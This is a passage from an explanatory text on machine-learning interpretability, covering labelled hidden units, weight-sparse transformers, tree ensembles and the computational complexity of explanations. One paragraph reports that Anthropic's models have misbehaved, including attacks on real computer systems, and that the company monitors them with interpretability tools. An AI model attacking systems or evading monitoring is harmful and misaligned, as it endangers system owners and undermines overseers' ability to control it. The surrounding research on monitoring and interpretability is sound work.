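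inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested a different part of the case. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of unit outputs for each token, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They did this for one model, and they left alone a group of units that is always active. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error and measured how many units 23 open models needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But larger models have so many more units that the number needed for each token was about twenty times as high. Larger models are therefore sparser as a percentage, and yet a person who wanted to follow one prediction would have many more units to read.

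### What labels would add to the formula

Even a perfect set of labels would be a different kind of explanation from a regression weight. In a regression, the feature is labelled "debt" before any training, and its weight of −0.10 is written in the formula. Researchers have to find a hidden unit's label by experiment, and it may not hold for inputs they have not tried. The first unit of the currency network seems to mean "both currencies are euros". That label fits the four kinds of borrower, but if the features could take any value, inputs of 3 and −1 would also turn the unit on, although their signs differ.

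This is why *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) returns to the original motives for studying the insides of networks, one of which was that models can behave in new and harmful ways in situations nobody anticipated. Labels that researchers have tested on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. The companion paper's third test partly addresses this problem by using text from outside the collection, but that text was written to fit the label.

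Labelled units therefore fall between intrinsic and post hoc explanations. The unit is part of the network's computation, so switching it off changes the output. Its label is only a description and can be rewritten without affecting the output, as can the scores from feature-attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the inputs after training.

### From parts to the whole computation

Labels for the hidden units do not show how the network calculates its output. In the extended currency network, an extra layer reverses the meaning of the score, but the first two units would keep the same labels. To tell whether matching currencies count for or against the borrower, one has to follow the weights through the later layers.

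The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries about combinations of units. To take a deliberately absurd example, a unit for pointed objects might be harmless on its own but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks. Twenty units that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, and labels for single units don't describe what those combinations do. Researchers can say what a unit does in the cases they have examined, but it's hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture.

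For narrow tasks, researchers can follow how units work in combination. About 100 units are enough to control whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. When a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, it uses one small set of units to get from the city to the state, and researchers can change its answer by changing those units. Facts are often spread across more units. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, though these units mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

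Labels would not make a large network simulatable either. Reading one label for each unit of GPT-2 XL, at ten seconds per label, would take more than 850 hours, not counting the connections between units. Cammarata answers that understanding gets easier as more of the network is explained, because each explanation constrains its neighbours, as in a crossword. He also expects AI agents to do most of the work. That could help researchers find errors in a model, but if the full account is too large for a person to keep in mind, the network would still be opaque to people in the same way that the 5,000-term score is.

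### Training a network to be readable

Developers can also try to build a readable network from the start. For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with most of the weights forced to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so a person can see where its inputs come from and where its output goes, as well as label it. OpenAI's release of this work is on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

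Researchers gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task did not need. In one task, the model has to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit has one unit that detects quotation marks of any kind and another that separates single from double ones. An attention step then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text. A reader can follow this circuit in much the same way as a short program.

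At a given size, models with more of their weights at zero are easier to read but worse at predicting text. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and GPT-2 XL already has about 1.5 billion weights. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that readability needn't always reduce capability, since the design changes that made its last layer readable were meant to help the network learn. But he claims only that its units are readable, while Gao and colleagues attempted the harder task of making the connections readable too.

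### The retreat from complete accounts

Two of the largest research groups no longer make a full account of a network their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and other members of the Google DeepMind team, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team there had long tried to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

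Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Anthropic's models have misbehaved in ways the company needs to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

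## Why does combining readable trees take away the readable path?

Deep networks are hard to read because their weights, and perhaps their hidden units, have no plain meaning. An ensemble can be hard to read even if it consists entirely of small decision trees that are easy to follow. Bagging, random forests and boosting usually predict better than a single tree because they combine many different trees, but because the trees differ, no single path explains the ensemble's decision.

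### Bagging

A decision tree depends heavily on which cases are in its training data. In an essay on two approaches to statistics, Breiman (2001) reported that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases. If two features separate the cases about equally well, removing a few cases can change which one the tree tests first, and all the later tests depend on that choice.

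Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, made use of this instability. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", then has four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 loans at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some loans come up several times and about 37 per cent never do.
2. Train a tree on this sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps, for example 50 times.
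4. For a new applicant, take the most common answer among the 50 trees, or the average if the answer is a number.

Each tree has errors that come from the accidents of its own sample, and averaging partly cancels them out. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, a handbook chapter by Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), gives the formula for B trees whose predictions each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another:

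variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B

The variance measures how much a prediction would change if the bank had trained on different data. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.6, averaging 100 trees reduces the variance from 1 to 0.604. Adding more trees hardly reduces it further, because the first term, ρσ², stays at 0.6.

In Breiman's tests on 11 datasets, bagging reduced the error rate of classification trees by 6 to 77 per cent. It made no difference to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which hardly change from one sample to another. Breiman also acknowledged that "what one loses, with the trees, is a simple and interpretable structure."

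### Random forests

Bagged trees often resemble one another. If debt is by far the best predictor, nearly every tree tests it first, and the correlation between trees, ρ, stays high. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) therefore lets each split choose only from a few features picked at random. With 20 features and four candidates per split, debt is unavailable at 80 per cent of the splits, so those splits must use other features. If this lowers ρ from 0.6 to 0.2, the variance of 100 trees falls from 0.604 to 0.208.

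The individual trees may get worse, because they often cannot use the best feature. Breiman proved a bound that shows how the two effects combine:

error of the forest ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

For a yes-or-no outcome, s is the average share of trees that are right minus the share that are wrong, and ρ is the correlation between one tree being right and another being right. If 80 per cent of the trees are right on average, s is 0.6 and the bound is about 1.8 × ρ, so halving the correlation halves the bound. Breiman expected the real error to be well below the bound and used the formula only as a guide.

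One of his experiments shows how weak the trees can be. He generated artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no features, none of which was much use by itself for predicting the class, and trained forests of 2,000 trees or more on it.

| Features considered at each split | Average error of one tree | Error of the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 2.8% |

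The forest can be right so often because the wrong trees spread their votes over nine incorrect classes, while the others all vote for the correct one. But a path through one of these trees usually leads to the wrong answer, so it would not explain well why the forest is right.

### Boosting

Boosting trains the trees in sequence, each one to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. AdaBoost gives more weight to the cases the last tree got wrong before it trains the next, then combines all the trees in a weighted vote. Gradient boosting, in its simplest form, trains each new tree to predict the errors that remain and adds its output to the sum so far.

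Suppose a bank wants to predict how many days late borrowers will pay, and has data on eight past borrowers. (The numbers are invented.) Each tree has only one split.

| Debt | Guarantor | Borrowers | Days late | After tree 1 | After tree 2 | After tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 3 | 10 | 11 | 9.5 | 10.25 |
| High | No | 1 | 14 | 11 | 12.5 | 13.25 |
| Low | No | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
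| Low | Yes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The first tree splits on debt and predicts the average of each group, 11 days for high debt and 3 for low. The second tree, fitted to the first tree's errors, subtracts 1.5 days for borrowers with a guarantor and adds 1.5 for those without. The third splits on debt again, adding 0.75 days if it is high and subtracting 0.75 if it is low. The total squared error falls from 24 after the first tree to 6 after the second and 1.5 after the third.

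Breiman's three papers include error rates for all these methods on the same public datasets:

| Dataset | Single tree | Bagging | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 6.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Radar signals | 11.2% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 26.6% |

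Combining trees often improves prediction a lot, though on the diabetes data AdaBoost did worse than a single tree. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He once showed Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, and one of them immediately recognised a slow district from one of the splits. He wrote that tracing the votes of 100 trees would be a Herculean task.

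However, a single tree's path is less valuable than these grades suggest. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Point Prediction* that conclusions about which features matter can depend on the sample used to build the tree. The path explains what the tree did, but if a few loans in the records had been different, the bank might have had a different tree and given the same applicant a different reason.

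### Trees that agree for different reasons

Suppose the bank uses a forest of three trees for the applicant who earns 40,000 euros, owes 15,000 and has been in the job for two years. The first tree is the one from the original loan example.

| Tree | Rule (amounts in thousands of euros) | The applicant's path | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With debt above 12, lend only if income is at least 50. Otherwise, lend only after a year in the job. | Debt above 12, income below 50 | Refuse |
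| 2 | With income of at least 45, lend unless debt is above 25. Otherwise, lend only after five years in the job. | Income below 45, under five years in the job | Refuse |
| 3 | With less than a year in the job, refuse. Otherwise, lend unless debt is above 18. | At least a year in the job, debt at most 18 | Lend |

The bank refuses the loan by two votes to one. The first tree refuses because of debt and income, and the second because of income and time in the job. Neither path alone explains the forest's decision. With the same debt and income but six years in the job, the applicant would still follow the first path, but the other two trees would outvote it. Someone who read only the first path would also think the applicant needs an income of 50,000 euros, when 45,000 would be enough to change the second tree's vote and win the loan.

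Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) examined what could replace the path in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*. One option is to join the paths of all the trees that voted with the majority. In their example, three trees identify orchids of the genus *Cattleya* from four yes-or-no features. For a flower with all four features, the joined paths list every one, though two of them, fragrant flowers and a certain pattern of growth, are sufficient for the answer.

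Fragrance and growth pattern guarantee that a majority of the three trees will vote for *Cattleya*, but which trees make up the majority depends on the size of the flowers and the number of leaves. No two of the trees give that answer from fragrance and growth pattern alone. A reader who follows the trees one at a time would miss this reason, because it depends on how their votes combine.

One compromise is to find feature values that fix the answers of more than half the trees. Takemura and colleagues compute such explanations by searching for features that can change while enough trees still agree. For the orchid, this method gives three explanations with three features each, and two of these explanations include a feature the forest did not need. Finding explanations with no unneeded features is much harder for forests than for single trees.

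### One feature at many thresholds

The three trees in the forest use debt thresholds of 12,000, 18,000 and 25,000 euros. The applicant's debt of 15,000 euros is too high in the first tree but low enough in the third, so it can count both for and against the applicant. In a single tree, the applicant would follow only one path, and a reader could see what followed from the debt at each threshold along it.

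*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a doctor who wants to check why a model with 200 boosted trees, each up to four tests deep, gave a patient a high risk of heart disease. One measurement from an exercise test might occur in 30 of the trees at 15 different thresholds, each time together with different features. These counts are illustrative, but they show why the doctor could not summarise the measurement's effect with one threshold. If every tree tested only this measurement, the doctor could plot the combined effect of the 15 thresholds as a staircase. But because the trees also test other features, each threshold matters only for patients who meet the other conditions on its path.

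Krishnamoorthy also counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read in real models, using 12 datasets, most of them medical. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular programs for gradient boosting.

| Model | Conditions in the whole model, average | Conditions for one prediction, average |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1,773 | 279 |
| LightGBM | 3,244 | 318 |
| Random forest | 8,759 | 342 |

At ten seconds per condition, a reader would need about 47 minutes to check one XGBoost prediction and more than 24 hours to read the whole forest. All but one of the datasets had fewer than 600 cases. The exception had 11,500 cases, and its forest had 51,150 conditions.

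The figures for whole models are somewhat inflated because a test counts once for every leaf below it. A balanced tree with eight leaves has seven tests but 24 conditions by this method. The figures for one prediction avoid this problem, though many of the conditions may overlap, such as "debt above 10" and "debt above 12". They also do not measure how hard each condition is to understand, as Krishnamoorthy acknowledges.

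### Later trees that mean little alone

Each tree in a random forest predicts the original outcome, but in a boosted model only the first tree does, and each later tree corrects the ones before it. In the late-payment example, the second tree seems to show that borrowers with a guarantor pay three days sooner than others. In the data, they pay a day later on average, 7.5 days against 6.5, because most of them have high debts. The first tree has already allowed for debt, so the second makes sense only as a correction to it.

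The effect of debt is also split up. Among borrowers with the same guarantor status, those with high debt pay ten days later. The first tree accounts for eight of those days, the third adds 1.5, and later trees add the rest in ever smaller pieces. Once a tree is in the model, its splits and values stay fixed, and later trees have to correct its errors. Krishnamoorthy attributes much of the opacity of boosted models to this way of training. If the bank instead fitted the values of the first two trees together, it would get the exact differences, ten days for debt and four for a guarantor, and would need no more trees.

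*DART* (Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach, 2015) measured how quickly the contributions of boosted trees shrink. On a dataset of CT scans, the average contribution of the 100th tree was about 15 orders of magnitude smaller than that of the first. Developers usually multiply every tree by a small constant, such as 0.1, so that no tree corrects too much at once. Doing so here reduced the gap to four orders of magnitude.

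These averages partly reflect the first tree's role in setting the overall level of the predictions. Positive and negative corrections also cancel out in the averages, but the first tree still had by far the largest contribution when Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach ignored the signs. The later trees mostly changed the predictions for a few cases and barely affected the rest. Together they still reduced the error, from 35.1 for the best model with 25 trees to 29.3 for the best with 1,000. A reader therefore can't understand the model from its first few trees, and the rest consist of hundreds of small exceptions.

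Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, found a similar pattern when they studied why a model's average prediction changes from one group of cases to another. For each tree in an ensemble, they calculated how much of the change its splits left unexplained. In one experiment, they compared breast cancer cases from January 1989 with later ones. The trees of a random forest left an average of 11.5 per cent unexplained, and those of a boosted model 19.7 per cent. Later boosted trees tended to leave more unexplained than earlier ones, while in the forest the order of the trees made no difference. Bewley and colleagues suggest that later boosted trees specialise in ever smaller groups of cases, but did not test this.

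Surprisingly, the best single tree left only 0.4 per cent unexplained in the forest and 0.5 per cent in the boosted model. So one tree can be almost enough to explain a change in the average over many patients. That doesn't make it a good explanation of one patient's prediction, which depends on a leaf in every tree.

### Regions that no tree contains

A decision tree divides all possible applicants into regions, one for each leaf, and the path to a leaf describes its region. In an ensemble, applicants get the same votes from every tree only if they share a leaf in all of them. The ensemble's regions are therefore the overlaps of the trees' regions.

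The three loan trees have four, four and three leaves, which allows 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations of leaves. Only 20 of these can occur, because the others contain contradictory conditions, such as a debt both below 12,000 and above 25,000 euros. The applicant's region has a debt above 12,000 and up to 18,000 euros, an income below 45,000 euros and at least one but less than five years in the job. None of the three trees has this region as a leaf.

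The ensembles in the breast cancer experiment had 100 trees with up to eight leaves each. This allows up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but nearly all of them are empty. A tree with eight leaves has seven tests, so 100 trees have at most 700. If these are spread evenly over ten features, each feature has 70 thresholds, which divide it into 71 intervals. This gives a grid of 71¹⁰ cells, or about 3 × 10¹⁸, and there cannot be more regions than cells. A bank with 100,000 applicants would find people in at most 100,000 regions.

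Everyone in an applicant's region gets the same decision, so the bank could still use the region as an explanation. But a path in a small tree has two or three conditions, while a region in this ensemble can need an upper and a lower limit for each of the ten features. With 70 thresholds per feature, those limits would also be close together. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that it refuses everyone who earns between 39,800 and 40,300 euros, owes between 14,900 and 15,200, and so on through the other eight features, but that description would fit hardly anyone else.

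### Turning a vote into one tree

We can restore the path by replacing the ensemble with a single tree whose answers always match the ensemble's. This works well for small ensembles. Suppose three trees vote on a loan. One votes yes if the applicant has a permanent job, another if they have savings, and the third if they have a guarantor. The bank lends to anyone with at least two of the three.

The equivalent tree first tests for a job and then for savings. If the applicant has both or neither, the vote is already decided. If they have only one, the vote depends on whether they have a guarantor. This gives one leaf for both, one for neither, and two for each case with only one, or six in total.

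Suppose there are 21 such trees, each using a different feature, and the bank lends if at least 11 vote in favour. The trees have 42 leaves in total, but a single tree that gives the same answers must have at least 705,432.

To see why, take an applicant with exactly 11 of the 21 features, who gets the loan by a bare majority. This applicant's path has to test all 11. If it left one out, someone without that feature but otherwise identical would follow the same path and get the loan with only ten votes. Now take another applicant, with a different set of 11 features. To end at the same leaf, this person would have to pass the same tests and so have all of the first applicant's 11 features. But then the two sets would be the same. Every set of 11 features therefore needs its own leaf, and the number of such sets is

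C(21, 11) = 352,716

The same argument applies to applicants with exactly ten features, who lack 11 and lose by one vote. The tree needs another 352,716 leaves for them, because the same leaf cannot stand for both approval and refusal. The total is 2 × 352,716 = 705,432. This is enough, because a tree that tests the features in a fixed order and stops once either outcome has 11 votes has exactly this many leaves.

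Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023), in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*, study what happens between these extremes. Replacing n one-feature trees with n − 2 larger ones is fairly cheap, as the size of each tree grows no faster than n². With a small fixed number of trees, the size grows exponentially. A lower bound from earlier work, which they cite, is proportional to

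(2ⁿ / √n)^(2/(T + 1))

where T is the number of trees. For one tree the exponent is 1, and for three trees it is ½, so the bound for three trees is roughly the square root of the bound for one. Ordinary trees can be even more expensive to merge. Akutsu and colleagues note that requiring n trees of size s all to agree may take a single tree with a size of around sⁿ.

### When the vote has a short description

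A combination of trees can lose the readable path and still have a short description. The 21-tree vote lends to anyone with at least 11 of the 21 features. A person can apply this rule by counting, and an applicant with nine features can see that two more would be enough. The equivalent tree has a path of 11 to 21 tests for each applicant, but the path is less informative than the count. For someone with all 21 features, it would include only the 11 that the tree happened to test first.

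Even with the short rule, a decision may have no single reason. An applicant with 14 features has C(14, 11) = 364 different sets of 11, and each set is a sufficient reason that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. Telling the applicant "You have 14 of the 21" is a better answer than listing any one of these sets.

The count works because every tree tests one feature and all votes are equal. Boosted trees with one split each can be simplified in a similar way, because they add up to a separate curve for each feature. Trained forests usually have deep trees that combine features, so there may be nothing simple to count. Audemard and colleagues proved that some forests cannot be translated into a compact list of combinations of conditions, any one of which is enough for a yes. A forest without such a list can still be readable. The list for the 21-tree vote would need all 352,716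 combinations, yet one sentence describes the vote. Whether a particular forest has a short description depends on the kinds of description allowed, and methods for compressing forests search for one.

These distinctions also show which levels of transparency an ensemble loses. A forest of hundreds of deep trees is too large for a person to simulate. Each test in a tree can still be put into a plain sentence, which may not be true of a hidden unit in a neural network. But a person can't combine these sentences to understand the whole model, and in a boosted model, a leaf's value has meaning only relative to the earlier trees. Algorithmic transparency partly survives, since Breiman proved that a random forest's error converges to a limit as the number of trees grows. However, the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues marks tree ensembles as failing at this level too.

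### Ensembles of models that were already opaque

Developers also build ensembles of neural networks and of kernel machines. Breiman listed neural networks among the unstable methods that bagging can improve. He later described training a small network 100 times on simple data with three features, each time from different random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error, each giving a different picture of the data. Averaging such networks can cancel out some of their errors, for the same reason as with trees.

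Combining neural networks or support vector machines causes a different loss, because these models had no readable path to begin with. Averaging the scores of ten networks gives a larger network, with the units of all ten side by side and one more sum at the end. Averaging the scores of ten support vector machines with the same kernel gives another weighted sum of kernel values, usually over more past cases. Explaining the result then requires understanding ten opaque models and how they combine.

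Stacking trains a final model to combine the predictions of other models. A bank might train a network, a kernel machine and a random forest on most of its loan records, then collect their predictions for the remaining loans. These predictions become the features of the final model, often a logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each one. The bank has to use loans that the three models were not trained on, because a model that had memorised its training cases would look far more reliable than it is. Stacking can improve accuracy when the models make different mistakes.

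Suppose the final model is a plain weighted sum:

score = 0.5 × network + 0.3 × kernel machine + 0.2 × forest

If the three models give an applicant 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.58. This formula is as easy to read as the original loan score, but its features are the outputs of other models. The bank could correctly report that the network contributed 0.40 points, but the applicant would not learn how income or debt affected the score.

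Even these weights are easy to misread, because the three models predict the same outcome and their predictions are usually strongly correlated. A low weight on the forest might mean that it predicts poorly, or only that the network already provides most of the same information.

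## How much harder is it to compute an explanation for an opaque model?

When a person cannot follow a forest or a network, a computer can still search for an explanation, such as the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the decision. For some kinds of model, a program can always find this change quickly. For others, every known method becomes impractically slow on some large models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this difference to compare kinds of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They define one kind as more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is fundamentally easier for a computer to answer. Researchers call this computational interpretability.

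### Five questions about one decision

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a guarantor, and to anyone who has both a permanent job and savings. One applicant has all three and gets the loan. Most of the research concerns five questions about a decision like this:

| Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Minimum change: how few features have to change to reverse the decision? | Two (the guarantor, and either the job or the savings) |
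| Checking a sufficient reason: do the job and the savings guarantee the loan, whatever else is true? | Yes |
| Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of features that guarantees the loan? | The guarantor alone |
| Counting completions: of the possible applicants with a job, how many get the loan? | Three out of four |
| Shapley values: how much does each feature contribute to the decision? | Guarantor 0.208, job 0.083, savings 0.083 |

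The Shapley values take the most work. Five of the eight possible combinations of features lead to a loan, a share of 0.625. We then fix the applicant's features one at a time and recompute the share each time. If the job comes first, the share rises to 0.75, so the job contributes 0.125. If the job comes after the guarantor, it contributes nothing, because the loan is already certain. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six possible orders. The three values add up to 0.375, the difference between 0.625 and the final share of 1.

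With three features, anyone can answer all five questions by listing the eight combinations, but each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. A fast program therefore has to use the model's structure to avoid checking them all.

### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a program can always solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

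A problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly. For example, if the question is "Can two changes reverse this decision?", anyone who names the right two features can prove the answer by changing them and running the model again, though finding them may take far longer. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. If the question is "Does having a job guarantee a loan?", one possible applicant with a job whom the bank would refuse proves that the answer is no.

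Deciding whether some pair of features guarantees the loan can be harder than either. Even after choosing a pair, someone still has to show that the bank would approve everyone who has both features, which is itself a coNP problem. Questions with these two layers belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Counting problems, such as how many possible applicants with a job would get the loan, belong to the class #P, which most researchers believe is harder still.

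A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The results below assume that the classes differ, as most computer scientists believe. Under that assumption, no program can be fast on every case of a problem that is complete for NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ or #P.

### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues classified four of the five questions for models with yes-or-no features:

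| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a tree, a program can find the minimum change by working upwards from the leaves. At each test, it records the fewest changes that would lead the applicant from there to a leaf with the opposite answer. The number at the top of the tree is the minimum change.

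In a linear model, the program ranks the features by how strongly they support the decision. The earlier points system (home 6, job 4, savings 2, landline 1) requires 6 points for a loan. An applicant with all four has 13 points. Removing the home leaves 7, and removing the job as well leaves 3, so the minimum change is two features. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason, which is the home.

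Explanations are harder to compute for networks because their units can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) computes "not x", and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". A network can therefore reproduce any logical formula without becoming much larger than the formula, so problems that are hard for formulas are also hard for networks. To show that minimum change is hard, Barceló and colleagues used a problem called vertex cover. Suppose each feature records whether a guard stands at a particular street corner, and the network outputs yes if every street has a guard on at least one end. With no guards, it outputs no. The minimum change from that input is the smallest number of guards that can cover every street, and finding this number is an NP-complete problem.

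In the table, networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which agrees with the usual view that networks are less interpretable. But neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, since linear models are easier for the smallest sufficient reason and trees are easier for counting.

Counting is no easier for linear models than for networks. The same is true of computing Shapley values, because the count follows from them. In the bank example, the Shapley values add up to 0.375, which is the decision, 1, minus the average decision. The average is therefore 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 8 gives the five combinations that lead to a loan.

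This tie makes linear models look harder than they are. Counting is hard for them only if the weights have many digits, so that nearly every combination of features can have a different total. If each of 50 features is worth a whole number of points from 0 to 10, there are at most 501 possible totals. A program can add the features one by one and track how many combinations reach each total, with only about 25,000 additions. For networks, counting stays #P-complete even with small whole-number weights. Barceló and colleagues also showed that a program can quickly approximate the count as closely as desired for any linear model, but not for every network.

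The ranking also does not reflect whether a person would understand the model, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. The 5,000-term loan score is in P for three of the four questions, although nobody could work through it. A tree with a million leaves does equally well. A program can quickly try every input to a network with only a few yes-or-no features, but the people in the experiment by Slack and colleagues could not predict how even a tiny network would respond to a small change.

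### Shallow and deep networks

The hardness proofs hold even for networks with only a few layers, so the classes in the table cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. To distinguish them, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the problem as small and measures how the running time depends on it. For example, deciding whether k guards can cover every street takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the map, which is fast for ten guards even in a large city. For other problems, such as finding k people in a large group who all know one another, researchers believe that any method's running time must include the size of the group raised to a power that grows with k.

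Problems of this second type form a hierarchy of increasingly hard levels. Barceló and colleagues proved that minimum change for networks with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as level t of one such hierarchy and no harder than level 3t + 7. Minimum change is therefore at most at level 10 for networks with 6 layers (t = 1) and at least at level 11 for networks with 36 layers (t = 11), so it is harder for the deeper networks if the levels really differ. The proof requires weights with few digits, and its bounds are too far apart to show a difference between networks with 6 layers and networks with 12.

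A network can be hard to explain because of its width rather than its depth. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied networks whose weights and unit outputs are all −1 or +1. Computing Shapley values for these networks is hard even if the number of layers is fixed, but it takes only polynomial time if the number of units per layer is fixed.

### What happens when readable models vote

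Barceló and colleagues did not classify ensembles. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles that decide by a majority or weighted vote, including random forests and boosted trees.

| Question | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
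| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of the decision | P | #P-complete | #P-hard |

A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. For the four questions that Barceló and colleagues studied, the last column matches their column for neural networks, so by this measure a vote among readable trees is as hard to explain as a deep network.

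The Σ₂ᵖ result needed a new proof because the one Audemard and colleagues had published for random forests had a gap. They attached a switch to each part of a formula and assumed that the smallest reason would consist only of switches, but it could also include the formula's own variables. Bassan and colleagues identified the gap and used a different construction.

When the weights are small whole numbers, the last two questions are easy to answer for a single linear model but hard for an ensemble of them. Without that restriction, they are already hard for a single linear model, so using an ensemble doesn't seem to make them harder.

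A program can quickly combine an ensemble of neural networks into one larger network, so any method that quickly answers a question about single networks also works quickly for ensembles of them. The same is not true of decision trees, because merging just 21 one-split trees into a single tree can require hundreds of thousands of leaves.

### Writing a formula as a forest

A short construction shows why the vote makes such a difference for trees. Take a logical formula that lists m combinations of conditions, any one of which makes it true. We can turn it into a forest of 2m − 1 trees:

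1. For each combination, make a tree that answers yes if all its conditions hold and no otherwise.
2. Add m − 1 trees that always answer yes.

A majority is m votes, and the m − 1 constant trees always vote yes. If at least one combination holds, its tree adds the vote needed for a majority. If none holds, the forest is one vote short and outputs no. The forest therefore outputs yes exactly when the formula is true.

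Suppose a bank's formula has three combinations: "has a job", "has no job but has savings" and "has no savings". The forest has five trees.

| Job | Savings | Tree 1: job | Tree 2: no job, savings | Tree 3: no savings | Trees 4 and 5 | Votes for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

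Everyone gets the loan regardless of their features, so an empty set of features is a sufficient reason. A reader could understand each of the five trees and still miss this.

The empty set is a sufficient reason for a yes exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula of this kind is always true is coNP-complete. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons in forests would also answer that question quickly, so the check is at least as hard.

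Making the trees smaller does not help much. The problem stays coNP-complete when every combination has at most three conditions, which a tree with only three tests and four leaves can check. Minimum change is hard even with two tests per tree. We can give each street a tree that answers yes if both of its corners are empty, and add constant trees as before. The forest then answers yes as long as any street is unguarded, so finding the smallest change that reverses this answer again means finding the smallest number of guards. Bassan and colleagues proved that all five questions stay hard when the ensemble's members have a small fixed size, and they attribute the difficulty to the vote rather than the members' size.

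Trees with a single split are an exception. Each tree's vote depends on one feature, so a majority vote of such trees is a linear model whose weights are whole numbers no larger than the number of trees. This puts all five questions in P. Boosted one-split trees also add up to a linear model if the features are yes-or-no, but their weights can have many digits, so counting and computing Shapley values can still be hard.

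These worst-case proofs show that no method is fast for every forest, but not that the forests banks and hospitals train are hard to explain. In the construction, nearly half the trees each give the same output for every applicant, which is unlikely in a trained forest. Logic solvers like the one Takemura and colleagues used can often answer such questions about real forests, although nobody can guarantee that they will finish in time.

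### Two linear models are enough

Computing an explanation for an ensemble of linear models can be hard even when it has only two members. Suppose four features are worth 3, 5, 6 and 9 points. One linear model votes for the loan if the total is below 14, and the other votes for it if the total is above 14. The bank counts a tie as a yes, so it lends if at least one model votes in favour and refuses only applicants with exactly 14 points.

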